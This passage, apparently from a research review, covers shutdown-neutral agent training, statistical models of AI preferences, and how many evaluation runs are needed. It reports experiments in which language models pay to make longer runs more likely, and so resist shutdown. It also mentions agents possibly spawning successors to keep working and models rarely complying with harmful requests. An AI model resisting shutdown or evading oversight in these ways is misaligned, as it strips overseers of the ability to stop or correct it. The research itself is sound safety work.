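In one proposal, a trajectory is a complete sequence of an agent's actions, up to the moment it shuts down. Under this proposal, the agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, such as completing more work in an hour rather than less, but none between trajectories of different lengths. When choosing only between running for a short time and running for a long time, it should choose randomly.

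The training uses small grid worlds where an agent collects coins. The agent shuts down after a fixed number of steps, but it can press a button to delay this. It plays many rounds in the same grid, and the reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a trajectory of the length it chose, i is the number of the round, a is how often the agent has already chosen that length, and k is how many lengths are available. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

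Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the short one ten times in a row. Choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9⁵, or 0.59, while choosing the long one multiplies it by 0.9⁻⁵, or 1.69. The agent would earn the most by alternating, but it can't observe or remember earlier rounds. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is therefore to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as possible.

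They measure the result with two scores. Neutrality is the entropy of the choice between lengths:

Neutrality = −Σₗ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's trajectory has length l. With two lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. A split of about 79% to 21% scores 0.75.

Usefulness measures how well the agent collects coins in the time it has chosen:

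Usefulness = Σₗ P(l) × (coins the agent collects on average at length l / most it could collect at length l)

In the first experiment, the agents were tested in the same grid they trained in. With the new reward, they averaged 0.99 on Neutrality and 0.90 on Usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 with an ordinary reward. The new reward also worked when the two lengths offered different amounts. In another grid, Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth anywhere from a tenth to ten times as much as the other.

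Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks and tested them on 200 grids that didn't appear in training. PPO and A2C are two standard training algorithms:

| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.74 | 0.77 |

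The higher Usefulness surprised the researchers. Agents with the ordinary reward had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suggest that choosing randomly kept the other agents from memorising those grids too closely.

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the task. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best short trajectory 564 times and the best long one 436 times. Its choices also varied within prompts. The researchers calculated Neutrality for each prompt, and the average was 0.97, whereas a model that always gave the same answer to a given prompt would have scored 0. The counts alone don't show this variation, because each prompt was different and the researchers shuffled the options, so such a model could have produced the same counts.

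The model also split almost evenly between the long and short trajectories even though the long one always offered a more valuable coin, by 1 to 25 points in the test prompts. When it chose the long trajectory, it never took the less valuable coin. So it consistently preferred more valuable coins, but that preference didn't settle its choice between lengths. By the small-improvement test, it had a preferential gap between the lengths and wasn't merely indifferent.

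### From even choices to accepting shutdown

One worry is that an agent trained to choose randomly between running for different lengths of time will also choose randomly between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that real decisions are rarely choices between fixed lengths. Whether or not an agent resists, it has some chance of shutting down soon and some chance of continuing to run, so resisting only changes those chances.

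The researchers argue that a competent agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to change those odds. Doing so would be like happily letting a coin decide and then paying to have the coin weighted. Resisting shutdown usually takes resources such as time or effort, so the agent shouldn't do it. This part of the argument depends on assumptions about how capable agents will behave, and the researchers call it somewhat speculative.

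A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong, tests this prediction on two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts let the agent make a long trajectory more likely by accepting a lower score at either length. For example, if a short trajectory is worth 10 points and a long one 20, an agent with a 20% chance of the long one scores 12 on average. Giving up 1 point at either length to raise that chance to 80% would increase its average to 17. An agent that maximises its average score will make this trade, but an agent that is neutral about length won't.

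Training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. It also reduced the share of prompts where paying was the most likely choice, from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama.

This is encouraging, but 30% is far from the zero the theory predicts. If an agent has ten independent opportunities to interfere with its shutdown and takes each with 30% probability, it will interfere at least once 97% of the time. Without the training, the figure would be over 99.9%. The improvement would be much larger at a temperature of 0, because after training, paying is almost never the most likely choice.

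The experiment also included prompts where influencing shutdown was better at every length, so a neutral agent should do it. The trained Qwen model favoured doing so, but the trained Llama model was reluctant. Part of Llama's improvement may therefore come from a general avoidance of influencing shutdown. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers accepts that the training isn't guaranteed to stop an agent from creating other agents to continue its work.

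### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that neutral agents give up too much for safety. Usefulness scores an agent only against what it could have achieved in the trajectory length it chose, so it doesn't count the coins an agent loses by choosing a short trajectory. If a short trajectory offers 2 coins and a long one offers 4, an ordinary agent always collects 4 and a neutral agent averages 3, but both score a perfect 1 on Usefulness.

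Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they should never pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they'd rather have kept the money. This reasoning is mistaken because it ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does the best it can for each possible length but ignores that it could make a better length more likely.

As Thorstad points out, the loss has no upper limit, since the long trajectory could offer any number of coins. But the loss is limited as a share of what an ordinary agent collects. An agent that chooses each of two lengths half the time averages at least half as many coins as an agent that picks the better one. If it chooses equally among ten lengths, that minimum falls to a tenth.

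Thorstad also questions whether the trade-off is necessary. An agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to, much as Thorstad's dog would like to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told. If developers can train agents to respect such requests, there's less reason to make them neutral about how long they run. But Thornley and colleagues see neutrality as a backup in case an agent's other goals turn out badly, and an agent with bad goals might not care about requests either.

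Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose the measure deliberately, because an agent that always picks the longer trajectory has the preference they want to avoid. They also expect neutrality to reduce usefulness less in the real world, where a neutral agent should act like an ordinary agent that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down. Similarly, a person who couldn't change the date of their death would still have reasons to work, plan and finish things.

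That resolves the worry that neutral agents would waste half their opportunities by tossing coins. It doesn't fully resolve Thorstad's objection, because an agent that treats its shutdown time as fixed also seems to have no reason to try to avoid an accidental shutdown in the middle of valuable work. How much this would reduce agents' usefulness in practice is unknown. Cullen and colleagues plan to measure how well neutral agents pursue goals when the score doesn't depend on the length they choose.

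## Can one set of preferences plus noise explain the frequencies?

The frequency for one pair of options rarely shows what produces an agent's choices. Frequencies for many pairs are more informative because they have to be consistent with each other. For example, an agent that picks A over B in 70% of runs and B over C in 60% should presumably also pick A over C fairly often.

A random utility model makes this expectation precise. It assigns each option a fixed value, or utility, and adds new random noise to every value each time the agent chooses. The agent takes the option with the highest total. On this view, the fixed values are the agent's preferences, and the noise explains why its choices vary between runs.

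### Turning frequencies into values

In Thurstone's model from 1927, the noise follows a normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses a slightly different bell-shaped curve that gives a simpler formula. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the values of options i and j, then

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Turned around, the formula converts a frequency p into a gap between two values:

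uᵢ − uⱼ = ln(p / (1 − p))

A frequency of 50% gives a gap of 0, 73% gives a gap of 1, and 88% gives a gap of 2.

Suppose an agent picks A over B in 14 of 20 runs and B over C in 12 of 20. The gaps in value, measured in log-odds, are 0.85 and 0.41, so A should be about 1.25 above C. The agent should then pick A over C in about 78% of runs, or 15 to 16 out of 20. One set of values explains all three frequencies if the tester counts 16, but not if the tester counts 6.

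With more options, the gaps never match perfectly, so software searches for the values that make the observed choices as probable as possible. It maximises

Σ wᵢⱼ × ln P(i over j)

where wᵢⱼ is the number of runs in which the agent picked i over j. Fifty options form 1,225 pairs but have only 49 independent gaps, so the model has plenty of chances to fail.

The frequencies depend only on the gaps between values relative to the noise, so the values have no unit of their own. An agent with strong preferences and a lot of noise can produce the same frequencies as one with weak preferences and little noise.

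### An exact fit for one-token answers

The formula is exact for an agent that answers immediately with a single token. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that sampling a token is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to every token's score and picking the token with the highest total. The scores act as the values, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. On an open-weight model, researchers can read these values directly instead of estimating them from choices.

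But this doesn't prove that the agent has stable preferences. Each prompt produces its own scores, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the gap between A and B will stay the same.

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments, each described by its expected return and its risk. All were risk-averse, though to different degrees, and their rankings were almost perfectly consistent. The strength of their preferences was less stable. Moving an option to another position could change its value to a model, and adding a third investment that was clearly worse than another could change the gap in value between the original two.

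Under the Bradley–Terry model and its extension to larger menus, adding a third option shouldn't change the gap between the first two. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* gives the example of someone whose preference between a clementine and a grapefruit shouldn't depend on whether cheesecake is also available. Buchanan and Foster conclude that instability in this gap becomes visible mainly when two options are nearly tied, since a small change can then reverse the choice.

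For an agent that reasons before choosing, the exact result applies only to the final token. The agent's overall choice frequency is an average over many reasoning texts, and an average of Bradley–Terry probabilities may not fit any single set of values.

### The case for coherent values

Mazeika and colleagues used a version of Thurstone's model for their 500 outcomes. Each outcome has an average value μ and its own variance σ², and

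P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The separate variances allow a model to be more settled about some outcomes than others.

The fitted values predicted choices on unseen pairs more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

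Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they get larger, and that some of these values are alarming. For instance, they calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

This evidence supports a consistent ranking of outcomes more than it supports the estimated strengths of the model's preferences. The researchers measured accuracy using only which outcome the model chose more often, so a fitted probability of 55% counted as correct even if the model chose that outcome 95% of the time. A stricter test would also check whether the preference strengths are consistent with each other.

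### Strong stochastic transitivity

One such test is strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates:

P(A over C) ≥ max(P(A over B), P(B over C))

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition. If A is at least as valuable as B, and B is at least as valuable as C, then the gap in value between A and C is the sum of the A-to-B and B-to-C gaps. Neither of those is negative, so the sum is at least as big as either, and a bigger gap means a higher probability. If the rates for A over B and B over C are 70% and 60%, the condition requires at least 70% for A over C, and Bradley–Terry predicts 78%.

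An agent can break this rule even if every one of its choices follows a perfectly consistent ranking. Suppose that in each run it uses one of three equally likely rankings, listed from best to worst:

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

The agent picks A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. The condition requires A to beat C in at least two thirds of runs, but it does so in only one third. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same value, so it predicts 50% for every pair and does not reproduce the cycle.

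This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century, with runs in place of voters. A majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even when every voter's preferences are consistent.

A mixture of rankings can't explain everything, however. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so the frequencies have to satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

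The three-ranking example is at this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If each option beat the next 70% of the time, the sum would be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, and no mixture of rankings could produce those frequencies.

### Which models have to satisfy the condition

Strong stochastic transitivity holds for models whose noise is independent and identically distributed, meaning that the noise on one option doesn't help predict the noise on another, and every option's noise follows the same distribution. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) define random utility models as having this kind of noise, so they state that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

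Economists usually use the term "random utility model" more broadly, allowing the values of different options to vary together in any way. This permits any distribution over rankings, so the three-ranking example is also a random utility model, even though it breaks the condition. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary criticising the paper *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, attribute this approach to the economists Block and Marschak. They treat it as one of two established ways to describe variable but transitive preferences.

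The distinction matters for the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because its variances can differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The model then predicts A over B in 63% of choices, B over C in 84%, and A over C in 75%. The condition requires the last figure to be at least 84%, so a single set of average values can break it. The model still can't produce a cycle like the one in the three-ranking example, because it always predicts that the option with the higher average will be chosen more than half the time.

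### Testing for several orderings

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items to compare in pairs. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment on how people think self-driving cars should behave.

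The researchers used four wordings, presented the options in both orders, and labelled them with randomly chosen letters. They measured how far the frequencies fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the shortfall with that in 1,000 data sets simulated with one preference ordering and independent noise.

The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly every case, and remained so when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But when choosing between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman. The average excess ranged from almost nothing to about 9 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

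The control for labels is weaker than the controls for wording and order. According to the published algorithm, the software drew two letters for each pair of items, and each item kept its letter in every wording and order of that pair. If a model tends to choose the letter Q, it will favour whichever item has that letter in each pair, which can create apparent inconsistencies between pairs. Such an effect can be strong. In Foster's results, Gemma 4's immediate choices in one game depended almost entirely on whether an action was called Q or F. Drawing new letters for every run would rule this out.

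To see whether several orderings fit better, Chawla and colleagues used a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(uᵢₖ − uⱼₖ)))]

Here πₖ is the weight of ordering k, uᵢₖ is the value of item i in that ordering, and αₖ is the chance that the agent tosses a coin instead of using the values. The effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), summarises the weights. Two orderings with equal weights count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.38.

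| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – | – |

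\* The fitting procedure didn't converge properly.

The mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. The improvement was largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for the other two tasks. This is better evidence for several orderings than the failed transitivity test, because random label effects wouldn't help predict unseen pairs.

The exact counts are less reliable. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so the true number could be higher. In tests on simulated data, the method also recovered the orderings less accurately when there were five.

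The human figure of 2.57 combines the answers of many people, who presumably disagree. The largest component, with a weight of 59%, protects children and pregnant women from sacrifice, while another, with a weight of 26%, favours doctors, executives and others of high status. For a language model, the different orderings come from repeated answers by the same model.

A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values, since several orderings also appear in questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the component with the most weight. This looks like confusion about Denver's size rather than a conflict between values.

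The mixture model found only one ordering in Gemma 4's Moral Machine choices, yet those choices still failed the transitivity test, with an average excess shortfall of about 3 percentage points. Something other than a mixture of orderings must have caused at least part of that failure.

### Choices that no mixture explains

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested whether any mixture of rankings could explain the choices of 20 open-weight models. They used five sets of gambles in six formats and read the probabilities from the first token of the answer. At a temperature of 0.2, the models met the condition for such a mixture in an average of 25 of the 30 combinations of gamble set and format. Gemma 3 27B met it in about 5 or 6.

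At a temperature of 2, the average rose to 28. Higher temperatures push every probability towards 50%, and a set of even splits always satisfies the condition, so the rise doesn't mean that the models' preferences became more coherent.

Giving twelve of the models a record of their previous ten choices made them less consistent. At a temperature of 1, the average number of cases that fit a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. A model may therefore show different preferences when it makes comparisons in one long conversation rather than in separate runs.

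A cycle can also come from a simple decision rule, without noise or competing rankings. One of the sets ran in small steps from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. An agent that ignores small differences in probability would always pick the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but between the two ends it would notice the difference in probability and pick the smaller prize. People sometimes choose this way. Song and colleagues found cycles in this direction in 222 of 6,000 triples, compared with 108 in the opposite direction.

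### What a mixture doesn't show about the model

Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament whose members have different values. They found that the model's choices look as if they came from several preference orderings, but they don't claim to have found such members in the model.

Each run contained only one comparison, so the researchers never saw a model follow a whole ordering. Different mixtures of rankings can also produce the same frequencies. If an agent uses the rankings ABC and CBA equally often, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens with ACB and BCA, or if the agent picks at random in each comparison.

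Correlated noise is another possibility. Suppose a model's reasoning sometimes emphasises social status and sometimes doesn't. Executives and doctors would then rise and fall together in its ranking, by amounts that vary from run to run. A mixture of a few orderings might describe this fairly well even if the model doesn't have a few separate sets of preferences. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from separate sets of preferences.

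The written reasoning could provide better evidence. If runs that emphasise status follow one ordering and runs that emphasise protecting children follow another, the components would correspond to something observable. An experimenter could then add a sentence about status to the reasoning and check whether the choices shift towards the predicted ordering.

### Choosing one gamble but pricing another higher

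Fitted values are more useful if they also predict what an agent does when the question changes. A classic test uses two gambles, such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30, both worth $9 on average. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose the safer gamble but set a higher selling price for the riskier one. No single value for each gamble can explain both answers.

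The same thing happens with language models. In a preregistered experiment with 28 pairs of gambles, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 chose between the gambles in some runs and priced each gamble in others. If p is the probability of choosing the safer gamble and q is the probability of pricing it higher, a randomly paired choice and pricing disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

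The average disagreement was 48% at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest. Some of this could be noise. When p and q are both one half, the formula gives 50% even though choices and prices agree on average. The difference between p and q, the smallest disagreement compatible with the two frequencies, is more informative. It averaged 34 percentage points at the lowest settings and 27 at the highest.

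Most of the disagreement between choices and prices was in the direction Lichtenstein and Slovic had found. More reasoning reduced the disagreement, but even at the highest settings, the models chose the safer gamble while pricing the riskier one higher in 25% of pairings, and did the reverse in 5%.

A possible explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the prize. Because the choices and prices came from separate runs, the experiment doesn't show whether a model would contradict itself within one conversation. But a company that uses an agent both to choose offers and to price them may also do so in separate runs.

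### From preference tests to games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate what an agent values from the mistakes it makes in pursuing it. They call their approach the Preference-Behavior Model. Apart from a constant factor, its preference part is

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

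where X is the agent's earnings, Y is its partner's earnings and E is the benefit to the environment. The weights m, q and e measure concern for money, equality and the environment. The number a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner, from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for one that cares only about the partner's earnings.

The behaviour part makes actions with higher value more likely, as in the Bradley–Terry model. It also allows for an agent that discounts the future, looks only one round ahead, tends to repeat its last action or occasionally acts at random. Without this part, an action that looked selfish because of poor planning would count as evidence of selfishness.

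The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games with a scripted partner, and told each model the partner's rule. In the public goods game, each token an agent contributes costs it money but increases the pair's total earnings. For example, if a contribution costs the agent 0.6 tokens and gives the partner 0.8, an agent that cares only about money should contribute if *a* is above 0.43. In one of the other games, players can contribute to avoid a shared loss, and in the other, they have to avoid overusing a shared resource.

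The same models also completed 15 standard tests of preferences, adapted from economics and psychology or designed for the study. In these tests, all three gave about equal weight to their own and their partner's earnings, but in the games the weight on the partner's earnings was close to zero. They also usually put less weight on the environment in the games than in the tests.

Poor planning can't fully explain why the models' behavior differed from their test answers. Even in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, the models earned more for themselves and were less generous than those answers predicted.

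Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. The agents in this comparison had instructions to care about particular things, such as equality or the environment. A model fitted to one game generally predicted choices in the others, without refitting, at least as accurately as a benchmark that was given those priorities and assumed perfect play. So the fitted preferences capture something that carries over between games, even if it doesn't match the answers to the tests.

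Preferences and mistakes can't yet be separated with certainty. A small contribution could come from selfishness or short-sighted planning, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting both at once doesn't guarantee a unique answer. They also used only one wording for each game and each set of instructions. Given how much wording has affected choices in other experiments, the difference between tests and games could partly reflect how the researchers presented them.

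### Do preferred outcomes motivate better work?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. Values fitted to these choices correctly predicted 94.4% of choices on unseen pairs.

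Then the models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. The researchers told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. For each task, they compared a piece written for an outcome the model valued highly with one written for an outcome it valued little. Other language models judged the quality without seeing the promised outcome.

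Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The models could produce better work, and the judges could recognise it. Work produced with an explicit request for more effort won 76.8% of comparisons with work from the ordinary prompt. The promised outcome could matter too. Work that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work from prompts with no stated outcome, even after the researchers removed refusals.

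These results are good evidence against treating a fitted ranking as a list of goals that drive everything a model does, but they don't show that the ranking is irrelevant to decisions. An agent that writes equally good essays for two causes might still favour one of them when dividing a budget. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions that are closer to that kind of decision, and the fitted values had some power to predict the answers. A tester who wants to know how an agent divides budgets should give it that task rather than infer the answer from its choices between hypothetical outcomes.

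## How many runs are needed, and what do they cost?

The number of runs depends on how precise the answer has to be. If an agent takes an option with probability p, and a tester runs it through the scenario n times, the observed frequency typically misses p by about one standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In large samples, the frequency falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. That distance is the margin of error, and it is widest when p is 50%:

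| Runs | 95% margin at p = 50% |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points |
| 20 | ±22 points |
| 40 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Rarer choices have smaller margins, but those margins are larger relative to the choices' probabilities. With 100 runs, an option with a probability of 10% has a margin of 6 percentage points, more than half the probability itself.

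Comparing two configurations takes more runs than measuring one, because both measured frequencies have sampling error. Suppose a tester changes one line of the instructions and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If the change cuts the share of runs in which the agent chooses A from 70% to 30%, about 20 runs before the change and 20 after are enough. If it raises the share from 50% to 60%, the tester needs nearly 400 runs before and as many after.

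Bjarnason and colleagues did a similar calculation for whole benchmarks. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of σ between passes, then detecting a difference of Δ between two agents takes about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²

passes per agent. With their median σ of 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 passes per agent and a 1-point difference takes 36. A pass covers 500 tasks, so 36 passes are 18,000 runs for each agent.

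### Small samples and extreme frequencies

The tester doesn't know p, so the formula uses the observed frequency instead. This works badly in small samples or when the frequency is close to 0 or 1. If an agent took an option in 0 of 20 runs, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the tester were certain that the agent never takes that option. If it took the option in 3 of 20 runs, the interval runs from −1% to 31%.

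Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the simple formula for large samples. They simulated 200 data sets of each size for each of 100 true success rates. Even with 100 results per data set, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

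Three other methods avoid the impossible results:

- The Wilson interval includes every probability p for which the observed frequency is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error at that p instead of at the observed frequency.
- The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, leaves out a probability only if a count at least as high, or at least as low, as the observed one would have less than a 2.5% chance.
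- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over p, updates it with the data, and takes the middle 95% of the result. With a uniform prior and k choices of the option in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

| Method | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50% to 90% | −1% to 31% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 48% to 85% | 5% to 36% | 0% to 16% |
| Exact | 46% to 88% | 3% to 38% | 0% to 17% |
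| Bayesian | 48% to 85% | 5% to 36% | 0% to 16% |

The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Standard software calculates either in one line of code, and for a single frequency the choice between them hardly matters.

### When nothing happens in n runs

An agent that never deletes a colleague's file in testing may still do so later. If it deletes the file with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no deletions in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no deletions can rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

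After 100 runs without a deletion, the deletion rate could still be as high as 3%. A company that puts the agent in this situation a thousand times could see about 30 deletions. Lowering that upper limit to one in a thousand takes 3,000 runs without a deletion. If the tester sees one deletion in n runs, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with many of them on rare occasions. They gave 313 such requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it replied once to each at temperature 0. When it replied 10,000 times to each at temperature 1, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

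The ranking of models can also depend on the number of runs. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request.

Another language model judged which replies were harmful, and with so many samples, its mistakes start to matter. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless replies is 63%. A tester who finds a single deletion in 3,000 runs should read that run before reporting a rate.

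### More scenarios or more runs?

A tester with a budget of 1,000 runs can spend it on one scenario or spread it over many. The best split depends on the variance between scenarios, σ_b², and the variance between runs of the same scenario, σ_w². With S scenarios and R runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

σ_b²/S + σ_w²/(S × R)

The first term depends only on the number of scenarios, so repeating the same scenarios doesn't reduce it. The second depends only on the total number of runs.

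Suppose an agent takes an option half the time on average, with a between-scenario variance of 0.15 and a within-scenario variance of 0.10. Then 1,000 runs give these margins:

| Split | Margin for the average over all such scenarios | Margin for one scenario at 50% | Worth this many independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenarios × 1 run | ±3 points | none | 1,000 |
| 50 scenarios × 20 runs | ±11 points | ±22 points | 81 |
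| 10 scenarios × 100 runs | ±24 points | ±10 points | 17 |

The first split is best for estimating how often the agent takes the option across a type of situation. But with one run per scenario, the tester can't distinguish an agent that always takes the option in half of the scenarios and never in the rest from one that takes it with a 50% probability in every scenario.

Fifty scenarios with 20 runs each are enough to tell those two agents apart and to find the scenarios that need more attention. Ten scenarios with 100 runs each give a usable choice distribution for each scenario. This second split is the better one for studying why an agent behaves as it does in a particular situation, or whether changing its instructions affects that behaviour.

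The margin of 24 points applies only if the ten scenarios are a sample from a larger set. If a company's agent will face only those ten situations, σ_b² drops out, and the margin for their average is only 2 points. Similarly, the σ in the benchmark calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues comes from repeated passes over the same 500 tasks, so enough passes can establish which agent is better at those tasks, but not which would be better at a new set.

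Prompt variants have the same effect as scenarios. If a tester runs 12 wordings 40 times each, and the wording completely determines the choice, the 480 runs provide only 12 independent observations of how the agent responds to wording in general. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped data like this and found that the simple interval was too narrow. A standard correction for groups didn't fully fix this in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

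Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of the 53 easiest GAIA questions, for 3,392 runs in total, and found an accuracy of 22.7%. Treating these runs as independent would give a margin of error of 1.4 points. The interval they report, which accounts for variation between questions, is 14.0% to 31.4%, a margin of 8.7 points.

### Estimating the two variances

The higher the intraclass correlation coefficient (the share of variance that comes from differences between scenarios), the less a tester learns by repeating a scenario.

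To estimate it, Mustahsan and colleagues calculated the variance between runs of each question and averaged this over the questions to get σ_w². For σ_b², they used the variance of the questions' average scores. They then checked how the coefficient changed as they added runs:

| Runs per question | GPT-4o, easiest questions | GPT-4o, hardest questions | GPT-5, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
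| 2 | 0.648 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.614 | 0.382 | 0.658 |
| 8 | 0.587 | 0.341 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.574 | 0.322 | 0.631 |
| 32 | 0.567 | 0.313 | 0.631 |
| 64 | 0.561 | 0.304 | 0.629 |

They conclude that the estimate settles after 8 to 16 runs per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

Most of the decline, though, comes from the formula used to calculate the coefficient. A question's average over R runs still contains some run-to-run noise, so the variance of these averages is σ_b² + σ_w²/R, not σ_b². With few runs, the extra term makes questions look more different than they are. For GPT-4o on the easiest questions, this effect predicts coefficients of 0.64 with two runs and 0.60 with four, close to the observed 0.648 and 0.614.

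A tester can subtract the estimated σ_w²/R to remove this bias. The corrected estimate will still be noisy, but the tester no longer needs 32 runs per scenario to keep the bias small. That leaves more of the budget for new scenarios, which make the estimate of σ_b² more precise.

### What the runs cost

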